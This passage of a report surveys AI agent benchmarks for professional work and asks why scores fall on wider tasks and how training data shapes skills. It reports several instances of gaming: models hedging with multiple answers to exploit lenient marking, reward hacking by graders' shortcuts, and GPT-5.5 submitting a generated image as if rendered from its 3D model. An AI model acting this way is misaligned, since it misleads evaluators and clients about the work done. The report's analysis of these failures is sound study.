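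They also worked in unusual conditions, with no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. One of the task authors told Mercor that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". A staff accountant who had closed the same company's books for a year would probably have done much better. The model worked under the same limits, but it can read many unfamiliar files in minutes, so the conditions probably hurt its performance less.

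The sample is also small. Twelve people are enough to show that a perfect score is far above the accountants' average, but not to measure the gap precisely. Claude's 20 attempts covered only four tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often it would fail on a different one.

At the US median wage for accountants, the accountants cost $10.35 for each requirement they met, 49 times the model's $0.21. Their low scores account for part of this gap. If they had met every requirement in the same time, the cost per requirement would have been roughly $3.80, or about 18 times the model's. Paying someone to check the model's tables would reduce the gap further.

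Mercor has a commercial interest in drawing attention to its benchmarks, but a perfect score does not obviously help it, because developers have less reason to buy tasks that their models already pass. Barton cautions that the results "do not mean accountants are replaceable". The tasks rewarded close attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions exactly, which models do best. They did not test client communication, asking the right questions or learning how a particular business works.

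The study is good evidence that leading models are faster and more accurate than accountants working alone on this kind of task, but much weaker evidence of how large the difference is in an ordinary office.

### The full-length accounting tasks

Simplifying the tasks seems to have raised scores substantially. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the top model on the full APEX-Accounting benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon, meets 71.5% of requirements, up from 56.4% for the best model in July 2026. The benchmark now has 100 tasks instead of 160, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but both are far below the perfect scores on the simplified versions.

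The full tasks came from 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience. A task requires between seven and eight files on average, and the model has to find most of them among the company's other records. The requests do not explain methods a competent accountant would know. In July, eight of the nine models did worst on schedules and accruals, where costs have to go into the right period, and the ninth did equally badly on data entry. Claude Fable 5 met 51.0% of the requirements in schedules and accruals and 59.4% in reconciliation.

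Benchek and colleagues examined low-scoring attempts by the three best models and attributed 59% to 79% of the failures to reasoning. Failures to gather information or follow instructions together made up about a quarter. Raising the spending limit from $1 to $50 per task improved only the models that had been running out of money.

Partial credit makes these results look better than a client would judge them. In July, no model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts, and the best completed 21.5% perfectly at least once. GPT-4 had averaged 85.1% on accounting certification exams in 2023, but that score was a poor guide to whether a model could close a company's books.

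### Banking, consulting and law

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to three other professions, with 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* describes 33 simulated workplaces that average more than 160 files each. Tasks include reviewing a contract, valuing a company in a spreadsheet and reconciling survey results. Most ask for a written answer, and the rest ask for a new or edited document. A model passes a task only if it meets every requirement in the rubric.

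The best model on APEX-Agents in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. The top score in February was about 30%, when GPT-5.2 Pro was already winning or tying 74% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks measure different things. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a newer AI system, describes GDPval as a test of the quality of a finished product, and APEX-Agents as a test of sustained work across many files under strict criteria. A GDPval judge can prefer a model's imperfect report because the professional's is worse, whereas a model that misses one requirement on an APEX-Agents task fails it.

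By September the top score was 68.6%, but on the revised version of the benchmark. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had been giving several answers to questions that had only one. The old marking checked whether the correct answer was present, so a model could gain by hedging. A banker valuing a company would not normally hand in one version using the average and another using the median, and leave the client to choose.

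Version 1.1 has 80 tasks per profession, or 240 in total. Its automated judge gives no credit for hedged answers, which lowers scores, for some older models by over 20% on the main measure. But three rounds of expert review removed ambiguities and made sure the files contained everything needed to find the one right answer. This raised scores, and Bennett and colleagues say the clearer tasks increased them overall.

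Claude Fable 5.1 scored at least six points higher on version 1.1 than on the original tasks, which gives a rough idea of how large the increase was. On the original tasks, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* shows it at 65.4% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. It was not in the top three for law, so it scored at most 66.5% there, the third-place score. The professions have equal numbers of tasks, so its overall score was at most about 62.5%, compared with 68.6% on version 1.1.

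The revision's effect may be larger. Mercor names partial credit as the main measure for the original leaderboard, whereas 68.6% is the share of tasks on which the model met every requirement. If the older figures are partial credit, the model's pass rate on the original tasks was below 62.5%, and the revision accounts for more of the rise. The published scores are therefore not enough to work out exactly how much of the rise came from better models and how much from clearer tasks.

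Better models seem to be a large part of the explanation, because scores kept rising after the revision. Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1%, with margins of error of four to five points. Mercor reports both pass rates and partial credit for this benchmark, so some caution about these figures is sensible too.

Differences in set-up also make scores harder to compare. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents use, ran APEX-Agents with each model's default reasoning effort, while Mercor uses the maximum, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on Mercor's leaderboard. Bennett, Datta and Vidgen (2026) warn that even a different revision of their agent software may change the results.

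Performance on the revised tasks also depends heavily on whether a model looks for information that nobody has pointed out. In version 1.1, the details that settle an ambiguous request are often in emails or old documents, and the instructions say so. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the company's messages in 93.1% of its attempts, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3's pass rate on the same tasks was almost 30 points higher when it searched, so it evidently could use the information when it looked for it.

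These scores alone do not show whether a model is better than a banker or a lawyer. The accountants' 37% suggests that professionals might score well below 100% in the same conditions. A model that passes 84% of the tasks may already do much better than most people working alone with unfamiliar files, but establishing that would take a study like Barton's.

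## Why do scores fall as task scope widens?

Models that match professionals on well-bounded tasks do much worse on larger and messier projects. In February 2026, the top model won or tied most of its GDPval comparisons, but the best agent produced acceptable work on only about 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Task scope, meaning how much a task leaves open, is probably part of the reason. But the benchmarks also differ in subject, scoring and set-up, so the difference in scores alone does not show that scope is the cause. Better evidence comes from a few experiments in which researchers made the same tasks longer or vaguer.

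### Six ways to widen a task

Suppose a tax adviser has to complete a client's return from a full set of forms. The task could become wider in at least six ways, any of which can happen without the others:

- The work gets longer, because the client owns 40 rental properties instead of one.
- The instructions have gaps. The client writes "please sort out my taxes" without saying for which years.
- The folder contains irrelevant or conflicting files, such as an old draft with different figures.
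- The records reveal a problem that nobody asked about, like income from a second country.
- The adviser needs something from other people, perhaps a missing bank statement.
- The client wants the result in an unusual format, such as a file for specialist software.

Test builders combine these features in very different ways, as Brand and Burnham found when they compared three benchmarks in February 2026.

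| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Devised by experts | Devised by experts, then made harder | Real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what the task needs |
| Usual output | Office documents | A text answer | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
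| Marking | Experts compare it with a professional's work | An AI judge applies a rubric | Experts compare it with a professional's work |
| Top score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length cannot explain the order of these scores, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle score. Models may have scored lower on it than on GDPval because of its cluttered folders, its all-or-nothing marking, or both. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval have similar marking and equally tidy files, but their tasks differ in both length and type of output, and models in early 2026 were generally weaker at multimedia work than at text. To find out how much each feature affects scores, researchers have to change it while keeping the rest of the task the same.

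### Length

A longer task gives a model more chances to fail. If a task has n steps, and the model succeeds at each one independently with probability p, the chance that it succeeds at all of them is pⁿ. If p is 99%, the model would get through 70 steps without a mistake about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49), and through 140 steps about a quarter of the time.

This calculation treats every mistake as fatal, but agents can often notice a mistake and fix it. An agent that caught and fixed nine out of ten mistakes would have an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, and would complete 70 steps about 93% of the time. The calculation also assumes that later steps are no harder than earlier ones, but they may be harder because the agent has more to keep track of.

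Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested the effect of length by extending the same basic tasks, either inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or joining several tasks together. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's wasted actions did not count. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website, for example, takes eight actions. They ran versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, and success fell with length in all four. As the tasks grew, planning mistakes and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint from the original request, came to dominate the failures.

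As tasks get longer, scores can fall much more steeply than independent mistakes would explain. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely when the task needs three moves in sequence. If each move independently succeeded 95% of the time, the agent would complete all three 86% of the time. The experiment uses models that are now old, and it does not perfectly isolate the effect of length because combining tasks also means managing several goals, but it is still the most direct evidence here that length itself lowers scores.

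Agents also have trouble judging whether a long task is finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, from reproducing experiments to playing games. Agents often failed these tasks even though many of their steps were fine. They stopped making progress, did not check that the work was complete, or ran out of budget.

Comparisons between different tasks are less consistent. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks that take a person under two hours, and that win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index was flat or rose slightly with the time a freelancer had needed. The Center therefore does not report a time horizon (the length of task a model can usually complete)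 for the benchmark.

These findings can both be right because models' abilities are so uneven. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. In a collection as varied as the Remote Labor Index, the kind of work seems to affect scores more than the amount of work does.

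A task can also be very long without being vague. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the old one.

### Unusual formats and specialist software

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of which someone had paid a freelancer to do. They span 23 categories, including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The freelancers took 28.9 hours on average, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. An agent receives the client's brief and input files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

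In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on six of the projects (2.5%). Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found that about 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some had more than one of these faults. Some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and in some sets of 3D images a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

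The top score has since risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the top rate in July 2026 as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher.

Some of this rise may come from better testing. Under-elicitation means that a test fails to get a model's best performance, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Brand and Burnham thought the first round of the Remote Labor Index was especially prone to this. Agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Some agents used a Linux desktop, which does not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable alternatives. Others had to generate video with a separate model, Veo 3, which had trouble rendering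 text. Scores also varied with the scaffold. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop, a difference of only about two projects.

For the newest results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The critic helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center did not report scores for older models in this improved set-up, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better testing. Better models must account for a good part of it, though, because Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8 under almost the same conditions. The main difference was that the Center let Fable 5 spend $150 per project instead of $50, because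 it costs more to run.

Even the best work still has obvious gaps. The Center shows three of Fable 5's projects (a ring design, an advertisement, and a floor plan with images of a bathroom) and says a client would not accept any of them as finished. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the same bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this. The Center's automated judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure, probably because AI judges, like AI workers, are bad at using the software involved.

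*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of specialist work, with projects collected from over 250 experts in 55 fields. Many of the projects had taken the experts days or weeks. Most tasks need a mix of typed commands and graphical programs. Where possible, a script compares the result with the expert's own, so the preferences of an AI judge have little influence. In June 2026 the best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks.

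The paper's figures for its hardest tier, which has 38 tasks, are inconsistent. One version of the abstract gives 2.6% as the average pass rate, but in the detailed results 2.6% is the highest score and represents a single task. Of the 15 main combinations of model and scaffold, four passed one task and 11, including the one with the best overall score, passed none, so the average is about 0.7%.

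When Sun and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 4.7's failures on *Agents' Last Exam*, about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They blame a lack of specialist knowledge, and note that agents often improvised a script where an expert would have used the field's standard software. If they are right, many of these tasks would be hard for the model even if they were shorter. Time limits and a poor scaffold don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores. Only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, and GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work, but only 23.3% on the *Agents' Last Exam* tasks that run on Linux, a command-line agent's usual environment.

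Scores on this benchmark have also risen quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised set of 122 tasks, with a pass rate of 45.9%. Its average score with partial credit is 77.4%, so it earned about 58% of the available credit on the tasks it failed. These tasks differ from the June set, so the increase from 24.0% does not measure progress precisely.

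### Scattered and conflicting files

The facts needed for ordinary office work are often spread across old emails, spreadsheets and chat messages. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark that imitates this, with 91 tasks in four invented projects, each lasting several weeks, in areas such as data science and corporate strategy. The projects contain nearly 2,000 files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the sources contradict one another. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the requirements than any other model tested, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

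However, the agent does each task in a separate run, without access to its earlier submissions, instead of working for several weeks. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task. AA-Briefcase therefore mainly tests whether an agent can find and reconcile information, and is weaker evidence of whether it can keep a project going.

Artificial Analysis also worked out how many files a model had to read to meet each requirement. The stronger models met about 55% of the requirements that depended only on the prompt, but about 40% of those that depended on five or more files. The scores of weaker models fell more. This suggests that scattered information makes work harder but does not prove it, since a requirement that draws on five files may also involve harder reasoning. A better test would put the same facts in one file for some runs and in five for others.

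Weaker models often overlook relevant files or submit nothing usable. Stronger models more often produce a plausible document that misses some of the requirements, a failure that is harder for a manager to spot.

Newer models do better on AA-Briefcase, but it is hard to say by how much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 now ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with an Elo rating of 1811. Like the GDPval-AA ratings, this rating does not show how many tasks the model gets completely right.

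### Problems nobody asked about

A client may not know enough to ask the right question. In the home-sale case described earlier, the agent answered Anna's question correctly but didn't mention the deadline for selling with the tax break. There is a deadline because the owner must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. A grader who checked only the answer to her question would have given it full credit.

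Not all models make this kind of omission. Surge AI ran the case five times with each of two models, and OpenAI's Astra missed the deadline every time while Anthropic's Opus found it every time. Current models can therefore notice an unstated problem, but a model that does so in one case may miss something in the next. In another case, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, and Opus 5.5 told them that they were not legally married, which Surge AI describes as an unverified assumption.

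Both cases come from *DAYJOB: Tax*, which Surge AI released in October 2026. It has 50 assignments with a median of 30 files each, including draft returns, contracts and photographs of handwritten receipts. In one assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, which could mean it owes tax in all of them. An agent has to make that connection without a hint from the client.

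The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. To pass, an answer must meet at least 95% of the requirements, so a largely correct tax return can still fail. Surge AI's announcement gives no score for human tax advisers, so it is unclear, as with APEX-Agents, how well a professional would do in the same conditions.

### Missing instructions

Patwardhan and colleagues ran the most direct test of missing instructions. They cut the prompts for GDPval tasks to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert judges found that GPT-5 did worse on these versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

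Because the tasks were otherwise the same, a difference in subject or file format cannot explain the drop. The experiment shows that vague instructions hurt GPT-5's performance, but it covered only that one 2025 model and an early version of the task set, and the paper's text does not include the size of the drop. Professionals were not given a matching test. They would probably do worse with the shorter prompt too, especially if they had never worked for the company, so the experiment does not show that vague instructions hurt GPT-5 more than they would hurt a person.

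Mercor's later results are consistent with this. Models scored higher on its clarified APEX-Agents tasks and simplified accounting tasks than on the original versions, but in both cases the builders changed several things at once.

A request can also contain all the necessary facts without instructions on how to proceed. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 professionals wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases they had worked on. Each question describes a situation and a goal in about 200 words, without listing any steps. For instance, a good answer about dismissing staff in Germany might need to include consulting the works council, which represents employees, even though the question does not mention it.

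Other experts marked the answers without knowing who had written them. They counted a question as solved if the answer scored at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and met at least 60% of a checklist. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and human experts solved 92.4%.

That gap probably overstates the experts' advantage. They answered only 33 of the questions, and each expert had written both the questions they answered and the checklist, so they knew what was on it. The experts met 94.9% of the checklist items and Fable 5 met 61.9%. Their scores for general quality, where having written the question helps less, were much closer, at 4.33 for the experts and 4.14 for Fable 5. The question writers had also revised their questions, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model could no longer meet more than 60% of the checklist.

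The experts' answers still seem to have been better. Judges ranked them above those of all six models 74% of the time. The 33 questions do not seem to have been unusually easy, since Fable 5's quality score on 32 of them was almost the same as on the full set.

*EuroExec* also suggests that length and messiness don't fully explain why models struggle. The best models failed more than 40% of its questions, even though the questions are short, come with no files and need no special software. They are difficult because they require deciding what matters in a situation.

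### Other people

These benchmarks cover working with other people less than any other part of task scope. In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets one prompt and submits one set of results. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that involve working in a team or dealing with a client, such as tutoring. AA-Briefcase includes thousands of messages between colleagues, but the agent can only read them.

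Leaving out interaction with other people probably makes test scores too high as a guide to jobs that depend on persuasion, negotiation or teamwork, but it may make them too low for tasks with vague instructions. A new employee who doesn't know which year's figures to use can quickly ask someone. An agent in a one-shot test has to guess, and may fail the whole task if it guesses wrong. Researchers could measure this effect by giving agents the same vague request twice, once with someone available to answer questions and once without. If scores recovered when agents could ask, much of the apparent weakness would come from the test, whereas not thinking to ask, or asking about the wrong things, would be a weakness in the agents.

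## How does the supply of training data shape where models succeed?

A frontier model can reconcile a set of accounts in minutes but fail to follow a rope across a photograph. Part of the reason may be that developers can get training data cheaply and in huge amounts for some kinds of work, and hardly at all for others. Task scope cannot explain the failure, because following the rope is a short task with a clear goal, and the photograph contains all the information needed.

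### Learning from text and learning from attempts

Models get most of their skill from two kinds of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of one). For example, if a letter contains the words "please find attached the invoice" and the model gives "invoice" a probability of 20% after the first four words, its error on that word is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make "invoice" slightly more probable, which lowers the error. At a probability of 50%, the error would be about 0.69.

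Public text includes vast numbers of invoices, contracts and cover letters, so a model gets many chances to learn how they are usually written. A stock-taking procedure that only one warehouse uses may not appear at all. Public text also mostly records finished work, such as a company's annual accounts, and leaves out the two hours someone spent hunting for a missing payment.

The supply of text is also limited. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes pretraining as limited by the available data and reinforcement learning as a new way to keep improving models.

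In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in early 2026, report that the model usually gets a task and an environment, meaning the files and software it can act on, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader is usually a program or another model. This kind of training requires a large supply of tasks and a dependable way to check the answers.

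In some fields, a program can check whether an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. Developers can train models on office work in a similar way by paying experts to write rubrics and having a model apply them, but the grading model's biases then affect the training.

### One training cycle on a spreadsheet

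One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Excel in which a model has to turn raw sales data into a pivot table (a summary table) showing revenue by region. A single training cycle might go like this:

1. The model receives the request and a file with 5,000 sales.
2. It attempts the task four times, each time in a fresh copy of the spreadsheet. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
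3. The grader compares each table with a reference answer. One attempt is fully correct and scores 1. Two have the right regions but count refunds as sales, and score 0.5. The last produces no table and scores 0.
4. The training program works out how far each score is from the group's average, using (score − mean) / standard deviation. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the results are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.
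5. The program adjusts the weights to make the steps in the correct attempt more probable and those in the failed attempt less probable. The two average attempts have no effect.

The model then moves on to another task. Real groups of attempts are larger. For example, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) used 16 attempts per task.

A task teaches the model nothing if every attempt gets the same score, because none of them differs from the average. Under pass-or-fail marking, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that all G attempts get the same result is:

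q^G + (1 − q)^G

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a model can almost do, and has trouble getting started on tasks it always fails. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that if a model makes eight attempts at a task, the chance that they all fail is 43% when it passes the task 10% of the time, and 66% when it passes 5% of the time. Partial credit helps in these cases because it can rank the failed attempts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

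Training also teaches whatever the grader rewards, which may not be what the developer wanted. If a spreadsheet grader checked only the totals, a model could type them in and never learn to build a pivot table. This is called reward hacking, and interviewees consistently named resistance to it as a key sign of a good task. Graders can also mark correct work as wrong. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data industry, OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a check of 138 of its tasks had found substantial problems in 59.4%. Software is one of the easiest fields to check automatically, so graders for office work probably have many faults too.

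### Why routine, bounded work is easy to practise

The month-end close suits both kinds of training. Textbooks, accounting standards and forum answers explain how to reconcile a bank statement, so pretraining covers the method well. New practice tasks are easy to make, because a program can generate a fictional company and a month of transactions, then add a duplicate payment. The program can record the right answer because it added the error itself. It can then change the names, amounts and error to make another task.

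Clear boundaries also make it easier to produce training data. Everything the model needs for the task fits in a folder, so the developer can copy the folder and run 16 attempts at once. The task has an end point, so it is clear when to grade each attempt.

*AgentMercury* (2026) describes a system that automatically generates business scenarios and their checks. A small model's average score on a set of office workflows rose from 12.3 to 15.7 after it was trained on them. The small gain and still-low score may be why developers continue to pay experts to write tasks.

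Other work is much harder to turn into practice for models, in some cases because it depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily write down. An experienced auditor may suspect from a finance director's vague answers that the stock figures are wrong, without being able to state the rule behind the suspicion. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that models do not inherently know how a particular company does a task under its own systems and policies. He has an interest in saying so because he sells a remedy, but the claim is plausible.

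Confidential work leaves few public examples. Merger negotiations, internal investigations and patients' records mostly stay private, so a developer who wants realistic training examples has to buy access to real material or have experts invent it.

Slow feedback is another obstacle. A company that opens a factory in Poland may not know for five years whether it was a good idea, and it cannot open 16 factories to compare the results. Experts can mark the company's plan straight away, but a model trained on their marks learns to write plans that experts like, and some of those plans would still fail.

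This account fits the financial-modelling study described earlier, in which every agent did better on mechanical requirements than on ones that needed judgment. But the study does not confirm the account, because judgment might be harder for models even with plenty of training data.

### The market for practice tasks

Developers now spend large sums to fill gaps in their training data. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Maths and coding tasks came first, but by early 2026 office workflows such as filing expense reports, making slides and updating customer records were a major growth area.

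Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

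The computing power used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, cost $480. If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that buyers should not economise on them, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

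Mercor shows how quickly this market has grown. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026. Its revenue was running at over $2 billion a year by June. Mercor has a network of more than five million experts. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on.

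Chinese developers buy such material too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That estimate covers a broader category of spending than simulated workplaces.

This spending shows that developers expect more practice data to improve their models, and it gives a rough idea of which skills are likely to improve next. It does not show how much the data helps. To find that out, researchers have to compare models trained on different amounts of it.

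### Rare facts and rare tasks

The earliest good evidence concerns factual recall. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

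Rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, so Kandpal and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to certain questions. The model answered those questions less accurately, which is stronger evidence that the documents affected its accuracy.

*Embers of Autoregression*, also from 2023, found a similar pattern in skills. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same. Models also did better on common versions of a task than on rare versions that were no harder in principle.

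Both effects are weaker in later models. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant document made it depend less on what it had seen in pretraining, and today's agents can search the web or a company's files. A well-bounded task supplies the facts anyway. In 2024, McCoy's group repeated the skill tests on o1-preview, an early model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But on the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. These figures show that frequency in the training data can matter, but they are weak evidence of how much it matters now, because current models are far stronger than o1-preview.

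### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model close to the frontier. Moonshot made it by giving its earlier model, K3, much more reinforcement learning across what the launch post calls "hundreds of downstream domains". Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to break into software kept rising as this training increased.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the ability to exploit software flaws to security material in both the general data for mid-training (a stage of further training on selected text) and the mix of reinforcement learning tasks. Because anyone can download the model and no one can recall it, Moonshot removed the security material from both but kept general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the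 source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code that the model had chosen.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The K3 score comes from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

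The specific data clearly helped, since removing it lowered the score by 9.5 points and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But even without it, the model scored almost 48 points more than K3, so most of the improvement seems to have come from general training. That makes sense, because writing an attack requires reading unfamiliar code, finding a bug and testing repeatedly until something works, and ordinary programming tasks give practice in all of these.

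The case probably understates the importance of hacking data. Moonshot removed the material only from the later stages of training, so pretraining presumably still included text about security. Its filter may also have missed some relevant material, since ordinary code includes plenty of fixes for security flaws. All the scores come from Moonshot's own test, and a near-perfect starting score leaves little room for extra data to raise it. Even so, few developers publish scores for the same model with and without a type of data, and here the effect was moderate. Removing hacking data is probably not enough to produce a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking.

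### Simple pictures that models cannot read

General ability has not been enough for some image tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces *ActiveVision*, a benchmark of 85 picture puzzles of 17 types, released in July 2026. In some puzzles, the viewer has to count separate areas of grassland in an aerial photo. In others, the viewer has to follow a tangled rope and name the points it passes, or find every patch of cloth with a given outline. The viewer has to keep looking back at the picture because a short description can't include enough detail to solve the puzzle.

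Three people solved 96.1% of the puzzles on average, taking about half a minute per puzzle. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. When following a path, models usually went wrong within the first step or two. When counting, they missed a larger share of the objects when there were more of them.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, and made each puzzle nearly a hundred times as expensive. Writing code to analyse the image helped much more. An agent using Fable 5 reached 50.6%, but it took about 14 minutes per puzzle. Agents' code often misread shadows and textures, and the agents missed mistakes that were obvious from the picture.

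A shortage of training data could explain these results. People rarely write down where their eyes go as they follow a rope, and captions describe what a picture shows without recording the position of every object, so models may have very little text from which to learn this skill.

The puzzles would be easy to produce for reinforcement learning, though. A program drew each layout, so the exact answer was known, and an image model then made the drawing look like a photograph. A developer could generate unlimited puzzles this way, at least as easily as month-end accounts. The low scores may simply mean that developers had not yet trained models on such puzzles, since few customers pay for counting patches of grass. Even when a task is easy to generate and check, models will be bad at it if nobody trains them on it or on something similar.

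Model design is the other likely explanation. Current models generally convert an image once into a fixed series of tokens and reason over those, whereas a person can look again at any part of it. If the conversion loses the detail needed to tell two strands of rope apart, further reasoning cannot recover it. The tiny benefit from extra reasoning is consistent with this explanation, but also with a model that could return to the image and had not learned to do so.

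Zhang and colleagues did not train any models, so their study cannot settle whether data or design is the main problem. A developer could train an existing model on thousands of puzzles of ten types and test it on the other seven. A big improvement would suggest data, and scores that stayed near 10% would suggest design. Newer models may do better, but images were still the main source of mistakes when Kelly and colleagues tested models on easy questions in November 2026.

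### Do skills transfer to tasks that models have not practised?

Some researchers think the supply of data for each task matters less than it seems, because models learn general ways of working. If they are right, a model that has practised enough different tasks will also improve on work that nobody has turned into training data.

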